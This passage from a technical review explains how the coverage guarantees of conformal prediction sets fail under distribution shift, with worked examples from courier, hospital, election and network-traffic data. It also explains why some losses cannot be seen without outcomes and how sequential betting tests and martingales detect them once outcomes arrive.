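In the courier example, a fall in coverage to 85.2% would correspond to the standard deviation rising from 10 to about 11.4 minutes. This is a modest loss, and coverage later recovered. The intervals were also 12% narrower on average in time order than after a random shuffle, probably because the first intervals could not account for noisy records that came later.

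Barber and colleagues refitted their model at every step, unlike a firm that promotes a model once and keeps its threshold. Their 85.2% coverage therefore shows that frequent refitting on all past data can be insufficient to maintain coverage, but it is weak evidence of how far a fixed model's coverage would have fallen.

The same paper includes a simulation with two sudden changes in the relation between features and outcome. Coverage dropped steeply after each change, but its average was 83.5%, almost the same as the 83.8% in the simulation with gradual change. The difference between the two patterns can't be seen from the averages alone.

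### A different region, a different hospital

Barber and colleagues also tested a change of place. They predicted how the number of Democratic votes in each United States county changed between the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, using features such as income, education and age. They trained on the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, where polls tend to close early, and tested on the other 1,957. This split imitates election night, when forecasters predict the remaining counties from those that have already reported. Coverage in the test counties was 74.3% against a 90% target.

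*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a much larger change for models that predict chronic kidney disease. Eniolade developed five models with records from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, setting aside 60 patients for calibration and 61 for testing. A second test used 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The target coverage was again 90%.

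| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Empty prediction sets, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 0% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 22.7% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 1% |

The differences in the Vellore column are partly due to chance. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, the measured coverage of a sound method varies with a standard deviation of more than five percentage points. The fall to between 21% and 25% in Boston is far too large to be explained by chance.

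Eniolade gives the change in prevalence as one of the main reasons for the models' failure, but it cannot explain the loss of coverage alone. In Vellore, 62.5% of the patients had the disease, and in Boston 23.7% did. The random forest failed to cover two of the 61 Vellore test patients. Even if both were healthy, it would have covered 21 of the 23 healthy patients and all 38 with the disease. At Boston's prevalence, those rates would still give about 93% coverage.

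The other differences between the hospitals matter more. Seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled each with a typical value from the Vellore training data. The definition of the disease also changed, because the Vellore records contained a diagnosis, while Eniolade labelled the Boston patients with a formula based on creatinine, a substance that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

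Creatinine was also one of the models' features, so a model that used it sensibly should have ranked the Boston patients fairly well, but all five ranked them about as well as chance. Logistic regression was right for 23.7% of the patients, the share who had the disease, which is the accuracy it would get by labelling everyone as diseased. This looks more like a mismatch between two sets of records than a gradual change in patients.

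The study is therefore what Eniolade calls a stress test, rather than an example of ordinary drift. Eniolade warns that the Boston records, a small sample that its publisher released for developing software, cannot predict performance in a real clinic. But one part of the change could happen in a working hospital. If a laboratory feed stops and the software fills the gaps with typical values, the model loses information about every patient at once but keeps returning predictions.

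### Changes that raised coverage

Coverage can also rise after a shift. It rose by seven points in the three-class Stack Overflow dataset that Lee excluded. In the supply-chain data, CatBoost's coverage on payment terms rose by five points in the same months in which LightGBM's coverage collapsed.

The harm from excess coverage depends on how the prediction set is used. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses upper bounds to control spending by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through repeated calls to a language model. Before each call, the software forecasts its cost in tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge, and adds a safety margin. The call goes ahead only if the total fits the remaining budget. If calls become cheaper than forecast, the bounds cover the true cost more often than intended, and the software blocks calls that would have fit the budget.

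Besanson tested the bounds on 42,028 replies from stored ChatGPT conversations, keeping each conversation entirely in either the calibration or the test data. At a 95% target, split conformal prediction covered 95.2% of the true costs. A margin based on the normal distribution covered only 92%, because the forecast errors were skewed. The calibration and test replies came from the same collection, so the shortfall came from wrongly assuming normal errors rather than from a shift in the data, and it would have been present from the first day of live use. An organisation that finds 92% coverage some months after promotion should check whether coverage was ever 95%.

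### A hidden change in a simulated network

Stored data leave it uncertain exactly what changed. In a simulation, the researcher chooses what changes and can therefore observe what happens to a certificate after a change that the system does not record. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) provides a suitable certificate for a computer network whose operator chooses among several configurations. The certificate gives an interval for each configuration's average performance on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage here means the probability that this interval contains the true average.

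In the simplest version of their model, the width of the interval depends on the number of usable readings, a known limit on the noise, the number of configurations and the tolerated error rate. The performance readings affect where the interval lies but not how wide it is. Liu and Zhang state the premises openly, and one of them is that performance does not change over time. If every reading is usable, the half-width after m readings is

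σ × √(2L/m),

where σ is the limit on the noise and L is a constant that grows slowly with the number of configurations and the planned length of the experiment.

The main simulation has 24 nodes, five configurations, 200 rounds with two sets of readings each, and a σ of 0.08. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, L is about 14.5. If the operator uses one configuration for 50 rounds (2,400 readings) and its average performance is 0.60, the interval is about 0.591 to 0.609. If an unrecorded change then lowers the true average to 0.50, the old interval no longer contains it.

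More data make this worse at first. After another 50 rounds, the average of all the readings is about 0.55, and the half-width has shrunk from 0.009 to 0.006. The interval now contains neither the old average nor the new one, so its coverage is practically zero. These figures are calculated from Liu and Zhang's formula, not measured. A certificate can become narrower even after the quantity it describes has changed, because its width measures only the sampling error that would remain if the premises were true.

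### The measurements side by side

| Study | Type of evidence | Target | Coverage without the change | Coverage with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, supply chain | Later months, fixed models | 90% | 83.6% to 99.9% | 12.4% to 99.9% |
| Barber and colleagues, electricity | Records in time order, refitted model | 90% | 89.9% | 85.2% |
| Barber and colleagues, elections | Other counties | 90% | – | 74.3% |
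| Eniolade, kidney disease | Other hospital, seven features missing | 90% | 80.3% to 98.4% | 20.6% to 24.7% |
| Barber and colleagues, sudden changes | Simulation | 90% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Besanson, token costs | Same collection, no shift | 95% | 95.2% | – |

The type of evidence does not predict the size of the loss very well. Lee's largest drops came from testing on data from a few months later in the same records, and they were about as large as the drops from testing at another hospital. The supply-chain study is also the closest to the situation of a promoted model, since the models and thresholds stayed fixed while time passed, but it covers one exceptional event. In Lee's comparison from 2019, the same eight tasks lost between 0 and 2 points, which is probably a better guide to a half-year without such an event.

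### Records from live systems

None of the coverage figures in the table comes from a model in live use. Eniolade cites one study of a working system. Liou and colleagues (2024) examined a model used to predict malnutrition in a large healthcare organisation. They found that its probabilities no longer matched actual rates of malnutrition, that it was biased for some groups of patients, and that it needed recalibration after deployment.

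That study measured the calibration of probabilities, and the coverage of prediction sets cannot be inferred from calibration. If a model's probabilities were already too high at promotion, split conformal prediction would have allowed for this when it set the threshold, and coverage could still be 90%. Coverage cannot be inferred from accuracy either. On shipping condition, Lee's models became more accurate after July 2020 while their coverage fell from 93.5% to 21.8%.

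Live records of coverage are scarce, partly because few organisations plan to collect them, as the first section noted for healthcare tools. A hospital that records its model's accuracy can work out afterwards how often the prediction sets contained the true outcome only if it also stored the sets or the information needed to rebuild them.

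## Why the loss gives no error signal

Few live records of coverage exist, partly because live software does not need to compute it. Following one order through the courier firm's system shows why.

An order comes in at 14:05 for a parcel going six kilometres in light rain, with twelve couriers on shift. The software checks that no field is missing and that every value is within its permitted range. The model predicts 40 minutes. The software subtracts and adds the stored threshold of 16.4 minutes, rounds the results, and gives the customer a delivery estimate of 24 to 56 minutes. The reply goes out within a tenth of a second, correctly formatted and with a success status code.

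Suppose the standard deviation of the model's errors has doubled to 20 minutes, so coverage is down to 59%. All of these checks still pass, because each one uses only values available at 14:05. The parcel arrives at 15:11, after 66 minutes, which is outside the interval. No code could have detected the miss at 14:05, because the delivery time was not yet known. Li (2026) makes the same point about automated security systems in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. The coverage theorem controls the miss rate, but an operator cannot observe that rate at the time of prediction.

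The miss isn't a fault at 15:11 either, because the certificate allows 100 misses in 1,000 deliveries and this one looks like any of those. Software errors concern single requests, whereas a loss of coverage is a change in the miss rate, here from 100 per 1,000 to 411.

The width of the interval doesn't show the loss of coverage. It stays at twice the threshold, about 33 minutes, from promotion until somebody recalibrates, so a chart of average width would stay flat while coverage fell from 90% to 59%. Intervals scaled by an estimated local spread do vary in width, but that estimate comes from the features and from what the model learned on old deliveries, so it doesn't change if the same kinds of order become less predictable.

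### Label delay

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true outcome. For most parcels it is under an hour. A hospital that predicts deaths within two weeks must wait two weeks, and a lender may wait a year or more. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples where a live system cannot get outcomes immediately. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) adds that outcomes may be costly to obtain or may never arrive, as with the rejected loan applicants described earlier.

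The damage from a loss of coverage grows with the delay before outcomes arrive. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, each with a prediction set for the loan's status after a year, and coverage drops from 90% to 74% in January. By the time the first outcomes arrive the following January, the lender has made 12,000 loans under the old threshold. About 3,120 of their prediction sets will miss the actual outcome, instead of the 1,200 expected at 90% coverage.

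The first outcomes to arrive can also be misleading. Suppose deliveries are now 10 minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, so coverage is 63%. An analyst checks a batch of orders when their intervals end and counts only the parcels that have arrived. None of these can be a late miss, so coverage appears to be 94%. Counting every undelivered parcel as a miss corrects this, since its delivery time already exceeds the interval. Loans can have the opposite bias, because a default may show up within months, while full repayment is certain only at the end of the term.

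### The impossibility argument

During the delay, a monitor has only the live features, the model's outputs and the old calibration data. Three premises imply that these are not enough in general to detect a loss of coverage.

1. The monitor computes its result from these data alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers.
2. Two possible live laws give the stream of features the same distribution but differ in P(Y given X).
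3. Coverage is on target under one of these laws and below target under the other.

The parking rule provides such a pair of laws. It lowers coverage from 90% to 74% but doesn't change the orders that come in. The model computes its predictions and intervals from the features, so they also have the same distribution under both laws. The monitor computes its result from these data, so the probability of an alarm is the same with or without the parking rule.

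The feature distribution is the same with or without the parking rule, so the monitor raises alarms equally often in both cases. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of the months in which nothing has changed, it also raises an alarm in only 5% of the months in which the rule applies. If the firm made the monitor sensitive enough to raise an alarm in 80% of the months with the rule, it would also raise one in 80% of normal months. More orders would not help, because they would only make the estimate of that same distribution more precise.

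In practice, the second premise is the most open to question. If the firm records the couriers' positions, the parking rule will appear in the data as long walks at the end of each trip, and a monitor that uses the positions could tell the two laws apart. The argument therefore applies only to a given set of recorded data, and a firm can sometimes avoid its conclusion by recording more. The argument also concerns only guarantees against every possible change. Many actual changes alter the features, and a monitor may detect those.

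### Class-wise coverage without outcomes

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this argument for prediction sets that must reach their coverage target in every class separately. The theorem holds even with unlimited labelled cases from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled cases from after it.

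In the parcel example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 live photographs show a dented box and 900 show a clean one. Under the first law, 50 parcels are damaged, all in dented boxes. Under the second law, the photographs are the same, but a machine also shakes the contents of some parcels without marking the box, so another 50 are damaged in boxes that look clean.

Suppose the firm wants its prediction sets to include "damaged" for at least 90% of damaged parcels, whichever law is true. Under the second law, 50 of the 100 damaged parcels have dents and 50 are in clean boxes, so covering 90 requires covering at least 40 of those in clean boxes. Because the photograph does not show which clean boxes contain damaged goods, the firm has to include "damaged" in at least 80% of the prediction sets for clean boxes, or 720 sets. If the first law is true, all 720 of those parcels are intact, and the extra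 label is useless.

In the general theorem, the model's scores for some class in one region of the features are above the threshold that suffices elsewhere. The two laws differ in whether that class occurs in that region. Any method that covers every class under both laws without live outcomes must produce larger sets than necessary under one of them, even if it uses random numbers. Han and colleagues point out that coverage alone is easy to guarantee, because a set that lists every class always contains the true one.

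Additional assumptions can rule out one of the two laws. If the change is a covariate shift, the new features determine the new joint law. If it is a label shift, thresholds set separately for each class on the old data remain valid. Han and colleagues found that coverage stayed close to its target in a controlled test. A limit on how much more common any combination of features and outcome can become also limits the miss rate. If none becomes more than 1.5 times as common as before, a miss rate of 10% can rise to at most 15%. But the live features are not enough to confirm any of these assumptions.

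Without such an assumption, the firm needs live outcomes. For two classes and a 90% target, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 42 labelled live cases from each class to set a finite threshold for both with 95% confidence.

### Confidence under drift

Many classifiers report a probability with each answer, and a team might expect this confidence to fall when the classifier starts making more errors. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using classifiers that flag toxic comments. Each classifier reads an embedding, a list of about 900 to 1,000 numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. If a company updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier receives different embeddings for the same comments. Sahoo and colleagues imitated such updates by keeping the classifier fixed and disturbing the embeddings,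 in most cases with random noise.

Before the disturbance, the classifiers' AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. At the first noise level tested, it was 0.50, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, using fixed weights. It outputs "toxic" if the sum is positive, and its confidence increases with the sum's distance from zero. Random noise can raise or lower the sum, so it can change the sign and make the answer wrong without bringing the sum any closer to zero on average.

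A monitor could have detected the fall in confidence. The test set had 2,000 comments, so the standard error of mean confidence was below 0.006, and a fall of 0.12 is far too large to be sampling error. But the size of the fall is a poor guide to the size of the failure. If the classifier were well calibrated, a mean confidence of 0.73 would mean that about 73% of its answers were correct.

The study is weaker evidence about how easily a real update can break a classifier. Sahoo and colleagues tested no real updates. They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but by their own formula, Gaussian noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. That would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees.

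### A bound for uncertainty scores

A team can train a second model to predict the first model's errors instead of relying on the first model's own confidence. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) examines this approach for a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by expected return. A second model estimates how far each stock's predicted rank will be from its actual rank. Sanderink asks whether these estimates, taken together across all stocks, can show that the ranking model has stopped working.

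The answer depends on how much the features have changed. Let δ be the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all the stocks' features in good and bad periods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad periods that a detector flags and the share of good periods that it leaves alone. For any detector that uses only the error estimates,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ).

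The bound holds because the best test between two distributions has a balanced accuracy of one half plus half their total variation distance, and computing error estimates from the features cannot increase that distance. If δ is 0.2, no such detector can do better than 60%. If only the relation between features and returns has changed, δ is zero and the limit is 50%, which is chance. The bound also holds for detectors that accumulate evidence over many days, if δ is measured on the whole history of features. Sanderink does not claim the zero case as new, since research on data streams had already established that changes in P(Y given X) cannot be detected from unlabelled features.

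Stocks also move together. If their error estimates have an average correlation of 0.3, averaging over 100 stocks reduces noise only as much as averaging over about three independent ones.

In Sanderink's simulation on data from 2016 to 2025, the averaged error estimates distinguished bad days from good ones with an AUC of about 0.55. In a test on 10,000 images, the same kind of average reached an AUC of 0.955 when the images changed. When only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance, as the theorem predicts.

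A score based mainly on realised rankings did better on the stock data, with an AUC of 0.72, but the outcomes it uses are only known after 20 trading days. Using returns from part of that period shortened the wait. The exact figures may not carry over to other markets, because they come from one group of stocks and a ranking model that failed its acceptance test in the final period, but the theorem does not depend on them.

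### Empty prediction sets

Some losses become visible before any outcome arrives. Li fine-tuned six open language models to sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks, and calibrated their prediction sets. Li then applied each model, with its old threshold, to traffic from a different dataset. Coverage was zero in all 12 combinations of model and transfer direction, each with 2,000 test cases.

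| Model | Calibrated on | Used on | Accuracy | Coverage | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 | 77.9% | 0% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 | 77.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | RT-IoT2022 | CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.6% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | RT-IoT2022 | CIC-IDS-2018 | 10.5% | 0% | 100% |

The models in the first two rows still chose the right category more than three-quarters of the time. They lost their coverage because they had given their answers very high probabilities on the original traffic, which made the threshold extremely strict. The Qwen model in the last row, for example, includes a category only if its probability is at least 98.8%. On the new traffic, the true category's probability was never above 86.6%, so it was always left out.

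On the original traffic, about 96% of the sets contained exactly one category and nearly all the others were empty. On the new traffic, between 96% and 100% were empty. Anyone counting empty sets would have noticed this within minutes.

This does not contradict the impossibility argument. An empty set always misses the true outcome, so under every possible law the miss rate is at least the share of empty sets. If 96% of sets are empty, no law can give 90% coverage, and the third premise fails.

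Coverage can fall without producing empty sets, however. If the software had always kept the most likely class, the first Gemma model would have had about 78% coverage and no empty sets. An interval built on absolute error is never empty, so the courier firm cannot use empty sets as a signal. In Eniolade's kidney study, logistic regression produced no empty sets at the Boston hospital, although its coverage there was 23.7%.

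### Model disagreement

Other monitors check the features for signs that the model is likely to do badly. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M, which measures disagreement between versions of a model. If the training data leave several versions about equally plausible, those versions should agree on familiar cases and may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

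The last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over its outputs, from which D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions. For a batch of held-out cases, it measures how often each alternative differs from the model's normal predictions and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows what rates to expect when nothing has changed. D3M then does the same for each batch of live cases and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the held-out rates. It needs neither live outcomes nor the original training data.

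Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model's performance was known to have fallen. The table shows the share of tests in which D3M raised an alarm.

| Data after the shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected image test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

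The heart disease results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs at 50 cases. A standard test for any change in the features detected 98% of those shifts, but such tests also detect harmless changes. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where performance hardly changed, D3M raised few false alarms.

Its guarantees assume that disagreement rises when, and only when, performance falls. The parking rule breaks this assumption because all versions of the courier model would receive the same orders as before and disagree exactly as often.

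### Learned error estimators

Amoukou and colleagues also train a second model to predict errors, but they use it only to separate cases with large errors from the rest. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that most of the cases above it do have large errors. The monitor tracks the share of live cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen. In the courier example, the second model might flag long trips, and the furniture contract would set off the alarm.

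This can work even when the error estimates are poor. In experiments with artificial shifts on four datasets, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from other states and later years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms. The tolerance in that test was zero, so some missed shifts may have been very small.

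To limit false alarms, the method assumes that cases which are flagged but have small errors do not become more common than they were at validation. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of orders and one in five of these turns out fine, which is 1% of all orders. If that share triples to 3% and nothing else changes, the assumption is broken, although the alarm would be correct. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold exactly, but report only small violations in realistic settings. The assumption also does not cover harmful changes that leave the number of flagged cases the same, such as the parking rule.

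### Explanation drift

Szandala and Raczkowski look for a warning before coverage falls. Their model classifies graphs, which are networks of points and links, and a second program estimates how much the model relies on each link. Suppose the model can recognise a class from either of two patterns of links. If the first gradually disappears, the model relies more on the second, and its predictions remain correct. Coverage falls only when the second disappears too. A monitor that tracks which links the model relies on can therefore raise an alarm while the first pattern is disappearing.

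In simulated streams of 130 steps, the monitor warned a median of 8 to 14.5 steps before coverage fell under four kinds of gradual change, but gave no warning when both patterns disappeared at once. It combined two signals, the second of which Szandala and Raczkowski added after the first raised its alarm 14 steps too late in one of the four gradual changes. They also tested average predictive uncertainty for comparison, and it gave no early warning at any setting.

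The method assumes that the model has a second pattern to fall back on and that the change is gradual. Deleting one pattern from labelled data and measuring accuracy tests the first assumption before promotion. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 passed. For these models, the original signal gave median warnings of 14 to 29 steps under three kinds of gradual change. For the other 12, the alarm typically came after coverage had fallen.

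Some harmful changes do not affect what the model relies on. When links unrelated to either pattern became more common, coverage failed in all 30 runs. The original signal never responded, but the added signal did in 29 of them. On real Bitcoin transactions, none of the signals warned of the sudden closure of a darknet market, after which the model missed new illicit transactions.

### Which losses are silent in principle?

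All of these monitors work from the features and the model, so the impossibility argument applies to them. They can detect a loss of coverage only if the features or the prediction sets also change, which happens with some of the losses described so far but not others.

| Cause of the loss | Trace before outcomes arrive |
|---|---|
| Furniture contract | Long trips rise from 20% to 60% of orders |
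| Distances in kilometres instead of miles | Recorded distances rise by about 60% |
| Security models moved to other traffic | Almost all prediction sets are empty |
| Parking rule | None |
| Bicycle fleet for short trips, fewer vans for long ones | None |
| Choice of the best of 20 models | None |

The losses in the first three rows leave traces that anyone who checks can find, but only the empty sets prove that coverage has fallen. Lee's shift tests fired on all eight supply-chain tasks, including the one that lost almost no coverage. With the furniture contract, the firm can also estimate coverage by applying the old coverage of short and long trips to the new mix, which correctly gives 80%. If the parking rule took effect at the same time, the calculation would still give 80%, but actual coverage would be 72%.

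The coverage losses in the last three rows cannot be detected until outcomes arrive, unless the firm records something else that reveals them. The courier firm's delivery log contains the true times after about an hour, and from then on the loss stays hidden only if nobody compares those times with the intervals. A lender may have to wait a year to make the same comparison, and can never make it for applicants it rejected.

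## How the loss can be detected once outcomes arrive

When a parcel arrives, the courier firm can compare the delivery time with the predicted interval and record a hit or a miss. A single miss is little evidence of lost coverage, so the firm has to work out whether the miss rate has risen. How long this takes depends mainly on the size of the rise.

### Counting misses

The simplest method is a planned test. The firm fixes a number of outcomes in advance, counts the misses among them, and raises an alarm if there are too many to be plausible at 90% coverage. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. If p₀ is the miss rate at promotion and p₁ is the higher rate it wants to detect, it needs approximately

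n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

outcomes. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for the 5% and the 80%. To tell 85% coverage from 90%, n is about 250. The firm then expects 25 misses if nothing has changed and 37 or 38 if coverage has fallen, and it raises an alarm at about 33.

The table assumes 50 deliveries a day, as in the earlier example of good and bad days. Extra misses are those beyond the 10% that the certificate allows.

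| Coverage after the loss | Outcomes needed | Days | Extra misses during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 29 | 29 |
| 85% | 250 | 5 | 13 |
| 80% (furniture contract) | 70 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 74% (parking rule) | 30 | 0.6 | 5 |

Detecting a coverage loss half as large takes roughly four times as many outcomes, so a small loss causes more extra misses before the firm detects it than a large one does.

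Label delay adds to these times, by an hour or so for the courier firm. The lender from the previous section makes 250 loans in about a week, but the last of their outcomes arrives a year later, when it has made another 12,000 loans. If coverage has fallen to 85%, all these loans together will produce about 610 extra misses, only 13 of them from the 250 loans in the test.

The firm also has to choose the coverage level it tests against. Almost half of sound calibrations start with coverage slightly below 90%, and a large enough test against 90% would flag every one of them. If the firm tolerates two extra points of misses and tests against 88% instead, it needs about 775 outcomes to detect coverage of 85%, three times as many as when it tests against 90%.

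### Why repeated looks mislead

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test at one planned time. If the firm runs a separate test every month and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that daily calibration checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. If each test uses all outcomes since promotion, the tests share data and the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100% if the firm keeps testing.

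Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate on simulated data whose true mean never changed. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. But when they recomputed it as data arrived, at up to 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000, the share of runs with an error soon exceeded 10%.

The error is worse if the analyst uses the data to choose when to look. Shihab and Habib (2026), in *The Cost of Adaptivity*, tested a confidence band designed for one planned look at one metric. The band contained the true value 30% of the time when the look came at the worst moment, and never when there were also ten or more metrics to choose from.

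A firm that will test 12 times a year can run each test at 5%/12, or about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly false-alarm rate below 5% but raises the number of outcomes needed each month from 250 to about 480. It also doesn't combine evidence across months, so a slightly high count in March and another in April never add up to an alarm. Shihab and Habib's theory indicates that a better design can allow continuous inspection with few extra outcomes. For normally distributed data, the squared width of the best band grows with the logarithm of the number of metrics, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of possible inspection times.

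### Betting on misses

An e-process, which the Promote protocol used to control false promotions, combines evidence from all outcomes and stays valid no matter how often it is checked. For a miss rate, it can be a series of bets.

The firm starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each outcome, it bets 1/18 of its current wealth on a miss, at odds of nine to one. A miss multiplies its wealth by 1.5, and a hit multiplies it by 17/18. If the miss rate is 10%, the bets are fair, because the average factor is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 17/18 = 1. If the miss rate is lower, the firm loses money on average. Its wealth grows on average only if misses are more common than the certificate allows.

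Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce a large wealth. For any level c above 1,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c,

provided that, whatever has happened so far, the next case has at most a 10% chance of being a miss. To see why, suppose the firm stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches c. Since no bet has a positive expected gain, its average final wealth is at most 1. But in every run that reached c, the final wealth is at least c. If more than 1/c of runs reached c, the average would exceed 1. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, even if the firm checks after every delivery and never stops.

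The stake of 1/18 makes wealth grow fastest if coverage is 85%. The logarithm of wealth then increases by an average of

0.15 × ln 1.5 + 0.85 × ln 0.944 = 0.0122

per outcome. The alarm level of 20 has a logarithm of about 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 245 outcomes on average, or slightly more because the last bet usually takes wealth past 20. The planned test needed about the same number but had an 80% chance of detection by then. The bets reach 20 within 250 outcomes only a little over 60% of the time, and some runs take more than 500. In return, the firm does not have to choose the number of outcomes in advance, and it can detect a larger loss earlier. Under the parking rule, the same bets raise an alarm after about 47 outcomes, or one day.

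If coverage has fallen only to 88%, these bets lose wealth over time, because misses are too rare for a stake of this size. The best stake for 88% coverage is 1/45, and wealth then takes about 1,425 outcomes on average to reach 20. A firm that doesn't know the size of the loss can put half its initial wealth on each strategy and add up the results. The total is also a valid e-process, and it reaches 20 by the time either half has grown 40-fold. At 85% coverage, this takes at most about 57 more outcomes on average than the single best bet.

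### Conformal test martingales

The bets on misses use only whether each score was above or below the threshold. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a conformal test martingale that uses the whole score to test whether cases are still exchangeable.

1. Compute a score for each new case, such as the delivery time minus the prediction.
2. Find the share of all scores so far that are smaller than the new one, and break ties at random. This share is the p-value. If the new error is larger than 900 of 1,000 scores, the p-value is about 0.9.
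3. Bet on the next p-value before seeing it. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, and no strategy can expect to profit.
4. Multiply the wealth by the result of the bet, and raise an alarm when it reaches, say, 100.

One bet multiplies wealth by 1 + (p − 0.5), which gives 1.4 for a p-value of 0.9 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.1. It makes money if deliveries become slower and the p-values move towards 1. A second bet multiplies wealth by 1 − (p − 0.5) and makes money if deliveries become faster. Vovk and colleagues divide the wealth between these two bets and a reserve that doesn't bet. After each case, they pool 1% of the wealth in each part and share it equally among the three, so that the strategy can change direction. By Ville's inequality, an alarm level of 100 limits the chance of ever raising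 a false alarm to 1%.

The test used models that predict wine quality, trained on white wines and then applied to red ones. With a random forest and an alarm level of 100, the median delay was 70 red wines. Using the absolute error instead of the signed error raised it to 222. The fastest score had a median delay of 29 and didn't use quality at all, only the distance from each wine's chemical features to the nearest training example.

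A fast alarm of this kind may be unrelated to coverage. The distance-based score would also react to a change that left the model's errors as they were. Similarly, a martingale built on signed errors would eventually raise an alarm after the earlier change of route, which made couriers early instead of late but left coverage at 90%. That alarm would be correct, because the cases are no longer exchangeable, but betting on misses would detect nothing, because the miss rate stayed at 10%.

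The signal can also fade, because each new score joins the set that later scores are compared with. After enough slow deliveries, another one no longer has an unusual rank. In some of the wine experiments, wealth stopped growing after a while because the set included enough red wines that their scores were no longer unusual.

### Long quiet periods

The courier firm's bets on misses usually lose money while coverage stays at 90%. They are fair on average only because a few very lucky runs offset the steady losses in a typical run. After 1,000 deliveries at that coverage, wealth in a typical run is about 1/54,000 of its starting value. If coverage then falls to 85%, the firm first needs about 890 outcomes to recover its starting wealth, so the alarm comes after more than 1,100 outcomes instead of 245. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, the median wealth of a conformal test martingale after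 a million exchangeable cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

To avoid this, Vovk and colleagues adapt two older change-detection methods. CUSUM divides the firm's current wealth by its lowest earlier value, so the firm in effect restarts with a wealth of 1 at each new low. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the growth of wealth since each possible starting time, so it detects a change slightly faster at the same alarm level.

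The restarts weaken the guarantee. With an alarm level of c, a false alarm will eventually come, after at least c cases on average. The time to a false alarm also varies widely. In 100,000 simulations of the Shiryaev–Roberts method with c set to one million, the average was about 1.1 million cases, but a quarter of the false alarms came before case 320,000.

### Testing whether the miss rate has risen

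Podkopaev and Ramdas test only for harmful shifts, those that raise the risk by more than the firm's tolerance. For prediction sets, the firm first calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at validation. It then tracks a lower confidence bound on the average miss rate since promotion, built to hold at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates.

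The guarantee holds during gradual drift because it doesn't require the live cases to share one distribution. The procedure also works when outcomes arrive late or in batches. But it tracks an average since promotion, so a long period of good coverage delays the alarm, just as it slows the fall in cumulative coverage described earlier.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas built prediction sets with a 10% miss rate for photographs, then added artificial fog to the photographs at three strengths. They counted a drop in coverage of more than five percentage points as harmful. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm, although a person would notice the thinner fog too. Sets built for a 5% miss rate were larger and lost less coverage in fog.

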